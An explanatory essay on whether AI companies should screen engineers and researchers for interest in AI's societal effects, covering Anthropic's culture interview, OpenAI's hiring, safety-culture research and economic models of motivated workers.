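# Whether AI companies should hire technical researchers for their interest in AI's effects on society

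## What the requirement asks for

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, asks applicants for many of its engineering jobs to "care about the societal impacts of your work". Its *Staff + Senior Software Engineer, Inference* (2026), an advertisement for people to build the systems that deliver Claude's answers to users, lists this last of six minimum qualifications, after others such as experience with distributed systems and a willingness to pick up slack. The job is to route requests, spread work across thousands of chips and release new models reliably. None of the listed duties involves studying society or making policy.

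An *impact criterion* is a hiring requirement that a candidate show interest in, or concern about, AI's effects on society. It needs little defence for policy staff, who work on those effects, but people dispute it for engineers and researchers, and most employers do not raise the subject with them. Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched AI-related job postings in 22 countries for terms such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and found them in 0.9 per cent. In the United States the share reached 3.5 per cent for legal jobs, while postings for tech occupations generally discussed AI without such terms. The OECD had found a share below 1 per cent in most countries in 2022. Anthropic's sentence contains none of the search terms quoted here, so these counts measure a related practice and do not show how many employers use an impact criterion.

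By contrast, two comparable OpenAI advertisements don't list concern for society among the things an applicant should bring, though both include the company's statement that AI should benefit all of humanity. In *Research Engineer, Codex*, for a team that trains coding agents, OpenAI wants people who care about "product impact and model behavior". In *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, for a team that builds AI to automate AI research, it wants people who think rigorously about safety and privacy, along with scientific quality and scale.

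### Five things the phrase can mean

"Care" is a loose word, and what follows it varies across Anthropic's job postings. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, for research on keeping powerful models safe and honest, uses the phrase "the impacts of AI". *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, for research on how models work inside, adds the ethics of the work. *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* adds "responsible scaling", which echoes the name of the company's safety policy. These small differences matter because an engineer can care a good deal about AI and society while believing that the software she maintains affects neither. The phrase "your work" is a reason for her to reconsider that belief.

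Behind all these wordings lie at least five traits, and a person can have any one of them without the other four.

Curiosity about AI's effects is the wish to find out what the technology does to people. A new graduate might wonder how chatbots change the way children learn to write, yet have read almost nothing on the subject, feel no alarm about it, have no attachment to any employer and never have faced a hard decision at work. Her curiosity would closely match the work of one Anthropic team. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Societal Impacts* describes research into how the company's systems affect people and society, and Anthropic asks applicants to that team for an interest in such research. In another advertisement, for an infrastructure engineer, Anthropic lists curiosity about interpretability's role in AI safety and care about societal impacts as separate items.

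A well-read sceptic of catastrophic risk might have studied the arguments that advanced AI could escape human control, found them weak and lost interest. He might also be unworried, cut corners near a deadline and think Anthropic's sense of purpose overblown. Anthropic's advertisement for alignment researchers lists knowledge and care separately: familiarity with technical safety research is on one line and care about AI's impacts is on another. The sceptic might still have trouble getting hired. Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that candidates who discuss only product-level risks struggle in Anthropic's *culture interview*, a non-technical interview about values, motives and past conduct.

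The requirement could also mean concern about harm. A programmer may worry about AI-made weapons because of headlines, have no interest in reading further, distrust every AI company, and still approve a doubtful test result because her manager is waiting. Concern is also narrower than the advertised phrase. On its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells staff to keep both the benefits and the dangers of AI in view, and someone who joins to speed up medical research cares about societal impacts without being worried by them. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, describes something broader still. According to Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*, she told an interviewer that Anthropic looks for kind, compassionate and curious people who want to help others, a wish that need not involve AI.

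People show good conduct under pressure when they act safely even if it takes extra time, loses them money or upsets a colleague. An engineer who finds discussion of AI and society tedious may still stop a training run when the numbers look wrong, write up her own mistakes and tell a senior manager that a launch is not ready. These jobs do involve pressure. In its London advertisement, Anthropic asks for people who are excited about working long days during launches, a few lines above the requirement about societal impacts.

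The last trait is *mission alignment*, meaning agreement with an employer's stated purpose. The devoted employee who never questions the company has only this trait. He believes Anthropic's account of why it exists and leaves the rest to its leaders, so he doesn't worry, learn or get curious about AI's effects himself, and under pressure he does as he is told. Anthropic calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions", and at least one of its engineering advertisements asks in a single line for people who care about the societal impacts of their work and "are motivated by Anthropic's mission". Many applicants will have both traits, but someone can care about AI's effects and not be aligned with the mission because they have concluded that the company is making those effects worse.

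### Which jobs, and how much weight

Technical work at an AI company falls roughly into three kinds, and the reason for applying an impact criterion differs between them. One kind, capabilities research, makes AI systems more able. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* describes a job of this kind, working on the stage of training in which a model acquires most of its general ability. It lists the line about societal impacts under "Qualifications", separately from "Preferred Experience". Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* also has the line, for a job whose sample projects include speeding up an attention mechanism and scaling a training run to thousands of processors. Capabilities researchers influence what the next model can do, and they may be the first to see an ability that nobody planned.

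Safety researchers choose which dangers to study, so an interest in those dangers is nearly part of the skill. OpenAI wants applicants for one such job to be "motivated by agent safety", even if their earlier work was in another field. Infrastructure engineers are furthest from decisions about society, but Anthropic's inference engineers both serve customers and supply researchers with the computing systems they need to develop the next models. According to Anthropic's careers page, its engineers also do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering, so it would be awkward for the company to apply the requirement to only some of them.

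An employer must also decide how much the criterion counts. If it is a *gate*, the employer rejects any candidate who fails it, however strong the rest of the application. If it is a *scored factor*, it raises or lowers the candidate's total score. If it is a *tie-breaker*, it matters only between candidates who are otherwise about equal.

Suppose one applicant scores 9 out of 10 for engineering and 2 for interest in AI's effects, while another scores 7 and 8. A gate that requires at least 5 for interest excludes the better engineer. With a tie-breaker, the better engineer gets the job because the two are not close on engineering. If interest is a scored factor, the outcome depends on its weight. The better engineer wins 7.6 to 7.2 if interest makes up a fifth of the total, but loses 7.3 to 6.9 if it makes up three tenths. They tie at a quarter. A decisive objection to a gate may therefore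 be only a weak objection to a tie-breaker, and people who argue about "the requirement" without saying which they mean can easily misunderstand each other.

Anthropic's advertisements do not make clear whether interest in society is a strict requirement. The heading "Minimum qualifications" suggests that it is, but the same page encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. The alignment advertisement puts the line under a softer heading, "You may be a good fit if you". This is weak evidence that Anthropic demands more concern from infrastructure engineers than from safety researchers, since recruiters may have changed their template. Accounts of the interviews point more firmly to a strict requirement. Huxiu says that the culture interviewer holds a veto, so a low score rules out even a candidate who has passed every technical round. Moneycontrol Hindi's *टैलेंट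 के बावजूद नौकरी नहीं* (2026) reports Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that Anthropic has turned away many very talented people for lacking other qualities it wants. But the veto applies to the culture interview as a whole, so a candidate with little interest in society might still pass. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, reports that interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced, which bears more on conduct than on interest in society.

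### Safety culture and safety climate

The case for an impact criterion relies on the idea of *safety culture*, the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention safety gets in an organisation's daily work. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. In April of that year, a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test after its operators had put it into a dangerously unstable state. Aerossurance's *Chernobyl* recounts that on several vital points the operators broke no operating policy because nobody had set one out, and that nobody had made clear to their organisation how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power.

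The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited as INSAG-4, gives the standard definition of the term: the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. Safety culture has two components, a framework that managers are responsible for and the response of staff at all levels to that framework. The panel wanted individuals to have a questioning attitude, take a rigorous and prudent approach, and communicate. It expected workers to ask what could go wrong before starting a task, and what the consequences would be. They were also to stop and think if a problem arose, and to avoid shortcuts. Researchers have the further duty of staying alert to any misuse or misinterpretation of their work.

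INSAG-4 also says that senior managers should check that selection and promotion include an evaluation of people's attitudes to safety. This is the nearest thing to a precedent for the impact criterion, but it supports only part of it. It covers attitudes to safety at work, and the panel's test questions are about conduct, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly when quicker methods are available. An operator with no opinion about nuclear power's place in society could answer them all well. INSAG-4 also says that the working environment greatly influences individual attitudes, and it makes managers responsible for that environment. It could therefore be read as support for choosing people with the right attitudes, or for concentrating on the conditions that produce them.

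Safety culture took longer to put into practice than to define. In a follow-up report, the IAEA (1998) noted that nobody had adequately summarised its practical applications. The agency later widened the definition. The 2016 version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), refers to protection and safety in general and no longer to nuclear plants.

*Safety climate* differs from safety culture, though writers often confuse them. It is what employees say, when surveyed, about how much their organisation and managers value safety. Griffin and Curcuruto trace an influential definition to the psychologist Dov Zohar, who in 1980 described it as the unified picture that workers hold of safety in their organisation. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2018) distinguish the two by how researchers study them, culture through observation and interviews and climate through questionnaires. Campbell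 describes culture as a stable quality of an organisation that is difficult to change. If engineers at an AI company report in a survey that their managers take safety seriously, that is evidence about climate, but it does not show what those engineers do on the night before a launch. A workforce chosen for its faith in the company might also rate its managers generously.

### Three positions

Supporters of the impact criterion think an AI company should require every technical hire to be interested in AI's effects on society, because engineers and researchers make the choices that determine whether a system does harm and are often the first to notice them. Some opponents think the company should judge technical staff only on skill and conduct, because safe systems come from able people following sound procedures, whatever those people think about society. Others accept that concern for society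 matters but argue that in practice the requirement selects people who agree with the company, and so weakens the questioning it is meant to encourage.

These positions differ on four factual questions. There is little direct evidence from AI companies on any of them, so much of the evidence has to come from research on hiring and safety in other fields.

If interviewers cannot tell real interest from a prepared answer, the requirement fails in practice, even if its supporters are right about why it matters. The worry about agreement is different because it assumes that interviewers do detect a trait, but the wrong one. Mills quotes an anonymous applicant who admitted that they would be unhappy to see the company's shares fall to zero for the sake of safety, and who thought the interviewer disliked the answer. It is unclear from this one account which trait the interviewer was scoring.

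The requirement also turns away some good engineers and may discourage others from applying, but a reputation for caring about AI's effects on society can attract people. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports Dario Amodei as saying that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He describes only the people who joined, so his account doesn't show how many stayed away.

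The two sides also disagree about whether interest in society changes technical work once good procedures, managers and incentives are in place. Those who would hire on skill and conduct expect little or no difference. Supporters expect a difference in situations the procedures don't cover, like the one the operators at Chernobyl faced.

Finally, supporters expect people hired this way to object when the company is about to do something harmful. Critics who fear that the requirement selects for agreement with the company expect them to give it the benefit of the doubt. The same interview could produce either result, depending on whether it selects more people who care about AI's effects or more who believe in the company.

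## How AI companies test for it

Anthropic publishes only a short account of how it interviews engineers and researchers. On its careers page, it tells technical candidates to expect live coding and questions about their experience and motivation. For policy, operations and business jobs, it explicitly asks for "a genuine interest in the mission". It does not mention on the page that there is a culture interview, or explain who conducts it and how much it counts. Another version of the page, *Join the team making AI safe*, is no more specific.

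Fuller accounts come from journalists, applicants and former employees who mostly spoke anonymously, and two firms that sell interview practice. The firms talk to many candidates and some Anthropic engineers, but they have a commercial reason to make the process sound difficult.

### From the application form to the technical rounds

After reading the advertisement's line about societal impacts, applicants come to a question about the company. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the application form included the question "Why Anthropic?" and called for an answer of 200 to 400 words. Anthropic told applicants to write it without AI so that it could judge their own communication skills. By July the company had relaxed this rule. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks candidates to write the first draft themselves and then allows them to refine it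 with Claude.

Anthropic also says there that it uses Claude to create job descriptions and develop interview questions, but not to make hiring decisions. This is another reason not to read much into small differences in wording between its advertisements.

A recruiter then talks to the candidate for half an hour. According to *Anthropic's Interview Process & Questions* (2026), a guide by the interview-practice firm interviewing.io based on conversations with Anthropic engineers, strong candidates fail this call because they cannot explain why they want to work at Anthropic in particular, not just in AI. It also helps to know how the company differs from OpenAI, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues left because they thought safety should matter as much as building larger models.

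This part of the process tests knowledge of a company more than interest in society. An engineer who spends her weekends teaching older people to recognise AI-generated scams might do badly in the call if she had never thought about how Anthropic and OpenAI differ, while someone who had read Amodei's essays the night before might do well.

The next stages test skill. Candidates complete a coding challenge of 60 to 90 minutes, although people with a referral may skip it. In one version, they write a banking program that handles several types of transaction. The final round lasts four to five hours and usually has five sessions: two coding interviews, one on system design, one on company values, and one in which the hiring manager questions the candidate closely about a past project. The system-design questions can come from Anthropic's business, such as how to serve a large language model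 efficiently when demand rises and falls.

Interviewing.io's guide lists no question about AI's effects on society in any of the four technical sessions. Anthropic therefore seems to test software engineers on the impact criterion mainly through the "Why Anthropic?" answer, the recruiter call and the values session. The criterion may also come up in reference checks, since the guide reports that Anthropic asks referees how the candidate handled conflict and ethical friction at work.

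### The culture interview

Mills reported in August 2026 that every candidate has a culture interview, conducted by an employee nominated for the task. *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)* (Pelaez, 2026), an article for the coaching firm IGotAnOffer, lists it as a 45-minute interview for every candidate, whatever the role or seniority. Interviewing.io, which calls the session "company values", gives its length as an hour and describes the interviewers as non-technical. If the interviewers do come from outside the technical teams, they can judge how an engineer talks about a hard decision, but they may struggle to tell whether the engineer made the right one.

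Interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. The coaching firms report similar questions, including one about a time when something went against the candidate's values and one about someone the candidate admires but whose values they disagree with. Some questions are hypothetical and have no clear answer, such as what the candidate would do if AI were starting to feel sad. Pelaez found that one on Glassdoor, a site where people review employers and describe their interviews.

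Anthropic's interview is unusual for its follow-up questions. At most companies, an engineer can describe a project, explain what went wrong and move on to the result. Anthropic's interviewer also asks how the candidate felt at the time and how they feel about it now. Several candidates told interviewing.io that the interview felt more like therapy. A Bloomberg television presenter made the same comparison when introducing the reporter who wrote a *Bloomberg Businessweek* feature of 28 May 2026 on Anthropic's hiring. The two accounts may share sources, since *Bloomberg* also quoted interviewing.io's founder, Aline Lerner.

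The reporter contrasted the interview with the usual check on cultural fit, which she said makes sure an applicant is not odd. She said Anthropic wants people who think differently and push back, but also has a very defined sense of its culture and looks for particular people who suit it. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, a summary of the *Businessweek* feature, reports that Anthropic expects candidates to think critically about the company itself.

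Both coaching firms encourage some disagreement. Pelaez tells candidates not to agree with every aspect of the mission, and interviewing.io says interviewers respond better to thoughtful disagreement than to agreement. According to interviewing.io, interviewers care more about whether candidates will hold to their values under pressure than about whether they have the right opinions about AI. Of the five traits that "care" can mean, holding to one's values in this way is closest to good conduct under pressure.

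The same guide also suggests that mission alignment matters. Candidates who want to work on the most advanced AI but cannot explain why Anthropic puts safety first tend to be rejected, and interviewers look for people who have "internalized Anthropic's worldview". Both pieces of advice could be right if interviewers welcome disagreement about how Anthropic pursues its purpose but are less tolerant of disagreement about the purpose itself. Arguing that the company releases models too quickly might then be safer for a candidate than arguing that the dangers it was founded to address are imaginary.

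Pelaez comes closer to the advertised phrase, telling candidates that they do not have to be experts in AI safety but do have to care about what they are building. The article sorts Anthropic's questions into five groups, one of which covers the risks and societal impacts of AI. That group includes a question about what could happen if nobody monitored AI or made it safe. Most of the other examples are about technical safety, such as how to test a language model for a hidden ability or a bias, and none mention schools, jobs or elections.

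The questions also differ by role. Pelaez's three examples for software engineers are about a past project, the technical decisions in a project they ran from start to finish, and a technical misjudgement that caused a delay. Research engineers get questions such as which unsolved problem in AI alignment is the most pressing. This suggests that Anthropic questions researchers about AI's dangers more directly than it questions the engineers whose job advertisements list caring about societal impacts as a minimum qualification. The evidence is weak because candidates posted the questions from memory, and some probably came from other interviews. The list for software engineers also omits the moral quandary that, according to Mills, comes up in the culture interviews generally.

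A former employee told Mills that Anthropic gives its interviewers suggested questions but not a full script. The culture interview is therefore not a *structured interview*, in which every candidate gets the same questions and an interviewer rates the answers on a fixed scale. Two engineers with the same views could have quite different conversations.

Rapid growth makes it harder to keep culture interviews consistent. *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Gazete Oksijen, reports figures from Anthropic's share prospectus showing that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026. If all the additional employees passed a culture interview, the company held more than 4,300 successful interviews in 21 months, or about ten every working day, plus the unsuccessful ones. That many interviews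 require a large group of interviewers, each with some freedom over what to ask.

### The question about the share price

One applicant told Mills that an interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. Mills suggests that the versions may differ because the interview is not fully scripted.

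People disagree about when the question appeared. Two former employees told Mills that it was not previously part of the process. Candidates were already getting it in 2025, according to posts on Blind, a site where workers discuss their employers anonymously. Daniela Amodei said in a video posted about two years before Mills's article that Anthropic had held a culture interview "since day one".

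These statements can all be true. Amodei was talking about the interview as a whole, and the former employees may have left before 2025. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic added the question to an existing interview in 2025 or shortly before, though Mills gives no date from the company. Individual interviewers could also have asked something similar earlier, since they were not following a fixed list.

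The reason for asking the question is a little clearer. A source told Mills that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) presents the question as a response to the wealth that employees stood to gain. The article was published on 1 November, shortly before the company's shares went on sale to the public. It relies on Mills and on the Blind post that Mills quotes, so it is not an independent source.

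The scenario has some basis. In an essay at the end of November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, as Fore reported in December. The interviewer is in effect asking whether the candidate could accept the company keeping that promise.

An answer can still be hard to interpret. A candidate might dread the collapse because it would wipe out her savings, or because she thinks less careful companies would take Anthropic's place, which is a concern about society. An engineer with no interest in AI's effects could honestly reply that he would shrug and find another job. The question mainly tests how much someone values money compared with safety, so an interviewer would need to ask for reasons to learn much about interest in society. Mills's account does not show whether interviewers ask.

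### What happens to a candidate who fails

The published accounts agree that the culture interview matters a great deal, but they differ on whether failing it rules a candidate out. Huxiu reported that the interviewer holds a veto. According to The Decoder's summary of the *Businessweek* feature, failing the interview all but ends a candidate's chances. Interviewing.io describes a different procedure, in which the people involved try to reach a consensus and the hiring manager decides if they cannot.

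The difference matters when a culture interviewer objects to an engineer whom everyone else wants to hire. If the interviewer has a veto, the company rejects the engineer. In interviewing.io's version, the objection breaks the consensus but the hiring manager could still make an offer, so the requirement would work more like a heavily weighted score. If managers seldom overrule colleagues on questions of values, candidates would notice little difference between the two systems. Anthropic's careers page does not make clear which one the company uses.

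Anthropic recruiters told interviewing.io that the values session is where most candidates fail. Without figures, it is hard to know whether more people fail there than at any other stage or whether most of those who reach it fail, which would make it a far harsher filter. The coaches' commercial interest is also a reason for some caution, although they attribute the statement to the company's own recruiters.

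Anthropic gives rejected candidates no feedback on their interviews and asks them to wait 12 months before reapplying, unless their skills or experience change materially. Candidates cannot be sure why they were rejected, so an engineer may blame an answer about money when the interviewer was worried about arrogance. Accounts on anonymous sites are therefore better evidence of what interviewers ask than of why Anthropic turned someone down.

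### Whom Anthropic's leaders say they want

In November 2026, Dario Amodei described the people Anthropic avoids hiring, during a livestreamed conversation with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic rejects even technically brilliant candidates if they do not fit in with the team, according to Gazete Oksijen, which relied on a report in *Business Insider*. Amodei said he preferred people with low egos who work well with others and consider the public good. AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026) summarized the policy in its headline and noted that JPMorgan, which hosted the event, was one of the banks leading Anthropic's share sale. Amodei was therefore describing his staff to potential investors, who had their own reasons to want a cautious and cooperative workforce.

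Only the preference for people who consider the public good resembles a test of interest in AI's effects on society. Many employers avoid arrogant people. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes two who do, the head of a soft-drink company and a former personnel chief at Chanel. So some of the talented people Amodei talks about rejecting may have failed for reasons unrelated to AI or society.

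Burleigh writes mainly about Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Cherny told a conference in June 2026 that the company likes generalists, people with low egos, and empiricists. By empiricists he meant people who change their minds when the data or a customer proves them wrong. He did not list concern for society. He may have been describing what his own teams look for and assuming that the culture interview covers the rest. Daniela Amodei described recruits who are kind and curious and who also have strong communication and people skills, according to Fortune (2026).

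Dario Amodei has given trust between colleagues as a further reason to care about motives. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in February 2026, he said that he spent a third of his time, perhaps 40 per cent, making sure that Anthropic's culture was good. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* that he thought the company had done well at giving everyone faith that their colleagues were working "for the right reason". By November he said that he spent 40 to 50 per cent of his time on talent and culture. Screening every recruit could help to create this trust even if the interview were not very good at identifying motives, because each employee would know that the others had gone through it too.

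When a candidate accepts an offer because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. At a conference in 2024, he described asking recruits to write a document listing their reasons. Once a rival had received about five of these, he said, it would get sick of hearing the complaint and set up a team to do the same thing. The request comes too late to affect who gets the job. It is meant to put pressure on competitors, and it works only if Anthropic recruits people whom those competitors also want.

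### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about wanting technical staff who share its mission, at least in what it publishes for candidates. In its *Interview guide*, OpenAI says it seeks people who are passionate about building safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, for all of humanity. It lists collaboration, effective communication, openness to feedback and "alignment with our mission and values" among the qualities it looks for in candidates in general. On its careers page, Anthropic asks for interest in the mission only for non-technical jobs.

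OpenAI's interview guide describes no separate interview about values. Candidates discuss their motivations and goals in an introductory call with a recruiter or hiring manager, then take a skills test, which may be a coding interview or a take-home project. The final interviews take four to six hours with four to six people and focus on the candidate's area of expertise. OpenAI wants engineers to show well-designed solutions, high-quality code, good performance and thorough testing. An interviewer could still ask about the mission in any of these conversations, and OpenAI warns that experiences may differ.

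In July 2025, OpenAI's recruiters gave more pointed advice in *How to Stand Out to OpenAI Recruiters*, a sheet that accompanied a talk by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then head of recruiting. He had earlier worked on AI safety, according to the talk's page on the OpenAI forum. The sheet tells candidates to prepare a thoughtful answer to "Why OpenAI?". It also says OpenAI wants recruits whose curiosity extends beyond their own field to "the ethical implications of their work".

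That last phrase is close to Anthropic's "care about the societal impacts of your work", but OpenAI lists it under curiosity, alongside a love of learning. A candidate could satisfy it by finding the ethics of AI interesting, without being worried about anything. In the same sheet, OpenAI also tells candidates to "demonstrate impact", meaning that they should explain what they have achieved in their jobs and why they approached problems as they did.

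The two companies therefore ask for similar things in public but appear to test for them differently. Each wants to know why a candidate chose it over its rivals. Anthropic also sets aside a whole session for values, and candidates, coaches and journalists all describe people failing it. OpenAI's documents describe no such session and do not mention rejecting a strong engineer for lack of interest in ethics or the mission, though they do not rule it out. Judged only by published requirements, OpenAI would look like the stricter employer, so careers pages are a poor guide to how much weight a company gives the criterion.

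OpenAI once applied a related test to people it had already hired. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that the company tied pay to how well employees had absorbed its charter, a statement of the principles it follows in pursuing its mission. This gives staff a continuing reason to show that they agree with the charter, while an interview does so only once. OpenAI's interview guide still recommends the charter as preparation, but it does not cover pay, so whether the company still does this is unclear from the guide.

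Reuters reported in 2024 that Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had co-founded that year, vetted candidates for "good character". This is a broader criterion that could cover honesty, reliability or courage. It is closer to the conduct covered by Anthropic's moral-quandary question than to an interest in AI's effects. At the time, the company was only months old and had a handful of employees, and its founders could judge each candidate themselves.

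### The companies compared

| Company and stage | What the company asks or looks for | Of whom | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, application and recruiter call | Why the candidate wants to work at Anthropic in particular | All applicants on the form; software engineers in the call | Recruiters can reject a candidate after the call | Fortune on the form in 2025; interviewing.io on the call |
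| Anthropic, culture interview | A moral quandary the candidate has faced; in some interviews, their feelings about a safety decision that costs revenue or sends the stock to zero | Every candidate | Accounts differ: a veto, near-certain rejection, or an objection that the hiring manager can overrule | Anonymous applicants and former employees in Mills; The Decoder on the *Businessweek* feature; coaching firms; Huxiu on the veto |
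| Anthropic, references | How the candidate handled conflict and ethical friction at work | Software engineers | Not stated | Interviewing.io |
| OpenAI, hiring | Motivations, "Why OpenAI?", alignment with the mission, curiosity about ethical implications | Candidates in general | One of several qualities, with no separate interview described | The company's own interview guide and 2025 advice sheet |
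| OpenAI, pay | How well staff had absorbed the charter | Existing employees | Affected pay in 2020; current practice unclear | Karen Hao in *MIT Technology Review* |
| Safe Superintelligence, hiring | "Good character" | Candidates in general | Not stated | Reuters in 2024 |

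## The case for requiring it of every technical hire

Supporters of the impact criterion make four independent arguments for it. First, much careful work goes unseen, so a company has to rely on people who want to do it. Second, a company may one day have to give up a lot of money for safety, and its staff would have to accept that. Third, people who understand a danger may report it sooner. Fourth, candidates who care about safety give companies a reason to compete on it. Each argument depends on a different trait that "care" can refer to, so they don't all support the same test.

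### Choices that no manager sees

A researcher runs a hundred safety tests on a new model overnight and finds in the morning that it failed two. She runs those two again and the model passes both. Nobody else will know that she now has a choice between spending the afternoon finding out why the results differed and recording a pass so she can go back to the work her manager is waiting for.

Supporters believe that safety depends on many choices like this one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the general claim that how dangerous AI becomes depends largely on its developers and the societies that govern it. Most of his examples are company-wide decisions, such as what safeguards to install and whether to hold a model back when something looks wrong. The argument about hiring holds only if individual engineers' small choices also matter and managers can't check most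 of them. People who care about AI's effects must also make these choices more carefully than people who don't, and employers must be able to tell the two apart.

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about what their employer does, such as doctors committed to saving lives. In a simplified version, a worker chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. The burden of this effort is *e*²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. She gets a bonus *b*, and a private satisfaction *s* from achieving something she believes in, only if the project succeeds. Her expected gain is therefore *e*(*b* + *s*) − *e*²/2, which is highest when *e* = *b* + *s*.

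Suppose the employer wants an effort of 0.6. A worker who cares only about money has an *s* of 0 and needs a bonus of 0.6. A worker whose *s* is 0.4 needs a bonus of only 0.2. The employer pays the bonus only when the project succeeds, which happens six times in ten, so the expected cost is 0.36 for the first worker and 0.12 for the second.

The employer can also choose how much effort to pay for. If success is worth *v* to the employer, and the worker has no good offer elsewhere, the most profitable bonus is (*v* − *s*)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does. When *v* is 0.5, the indifferent worker gets a bonus of 0.25 and makes an effort of 0.25. The worker who cares gets a fifth of that bonus, 0.05, and makes almost twice the effort, 0.45.

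In this model the employer cannot see effort but can see whether the project succeeded, and pays accordingly. Supporters of the impact criterion have to extend the model to work whose results the employer cannot see either. An AI company can see whether an AI model launched on time, but not the accident that never happened because somebody spent an afternoon on two odd test results. It cannot pay a bonus for care it cannot observe, directly or through its results, so for this part of the job *b* is zero and effort equals *s*. The indifferent worker makes no effort and the other still makes 0.4. A generous bonus for launching on time could even give both workers a reason to skip the afternoon's work.

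That extra step matters because the model alone supports the criterion less strongly when employers compete for workers. When other employers are bidding for a worker, her own employer must raise the bonus until she is willing to stay. Besley and Ghatak show that the outside offer then fixes her effort. If both workers have an outside offer worth 0.18, both make an effort of 0.6, and the one who cares accepts a smaller bonus. AI researchers have plenty of other offers, so the model predicts that those who care will accept less pay but will not work any harder at the things their employer can reward. Caring would still make a difference in the part of the job their employer can't see.

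Besley and Ghatak also assume that all workers are equally able. Their result is a good reason to use motivation as a tie-breaker between equally skilled engineers. It doesn't show how much skill an employer should give up for a higher *s*, and a gate can require giving up a lot.

The satisfaction that *s* measures is closer to mission alignment than to an interest in AI's effects on society. A worker gets it only from an employer that has a mission, and gets more of it if she prefers that mission. At a company that pursues only profit, an engineer who worries about AI has an *s* of zero and behaves like everyone else. A company can also lose the benefit by changing course. If an engineer on a bonus of 0.2 comes to think that her employer has abandoned its mission, and her *s* drops from 0.4 to 0.1, her effort falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Besley and Ghatak warn that organisations with well-matched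 staff can become conservative because a profitable change may reduce motivation too much. Supporters might welcome that in a company under pressure to relax its safety rules.

The premise most open to doubt is that an employer can tell which applicants care. Besley and Ghatak assume that the types of employers and workers are "perfectly observable", though they accept that poor information can hinder good matches in practice. An applicant who wants the job has an incentive to claim an *s* of 0.4. The evidence they cite from real workplaces is mostly about pay. For example, for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for their managers than non-profit hospitals do. That fits the model but doesn't show that motivated people take more care when nobody is watching.

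### Accepting a loss

An AI company could build a model that would earn a fortune and then conclude that it was too dangerous to release. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considered this situation in *What AI companies can do today to help*, a February 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes. He wrote that he would not want to run a company at such a moment with "lots of angry employees and investors" asking what their shares were worth. He also worried that some of them would leak sensitive and potentially dangerous information. He advised companies to be selective about whom they hire and whose money they take, and to screen for people likely to support decisions like withholding the model.

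Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI and held equity in both. He has since joined Anthropic himself, according to *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. These connections give him an interest in AI companies' reputations. But a family with shares in both companies would lose money if either gave up a valuable product, so the connections don't obviously bias him towards this advice.

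His argument has four premises. A company may face such a choice. Its leaders will find it much harder to choose safety if the staff object. People who care about AI's effects are more willing than others to accept the loss. And they will still be willing years after the interview, when they have far more to lose.

Leaders decide whether to shelve a dangerous model, but staff matter too. A company that shelves one still needs engineers to guard it from thieves and find out what is wrong with it. If many of them leave for a rival that is prepared to release something similar, the company has given up its revenue without making the public much safer.

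Fore reports that at the price of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. For 5,300 employees, that comes to more than $210 billion. Early employees hold much more than recent ones, but a typical engineer could still lose more from a decision to stop than she would earn in decades of ordinary work. Anthropic's interview question about the stock falling to zero looks like a direct attempt at the screening Karnofsky recommended.

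This argument supports a requirement for every technical hire better than the argument about unseen work does, because one furious employee with access to secrets can do serious damage, however public-spirited the other 5,299 are. It applies equally to infrastructure engineers and researchers, since both hold shares and have access to valuable systems. But it supports testing how candidates would react to losing money, and someone could pass that test without any curiosity about how AI affects schools or elections.

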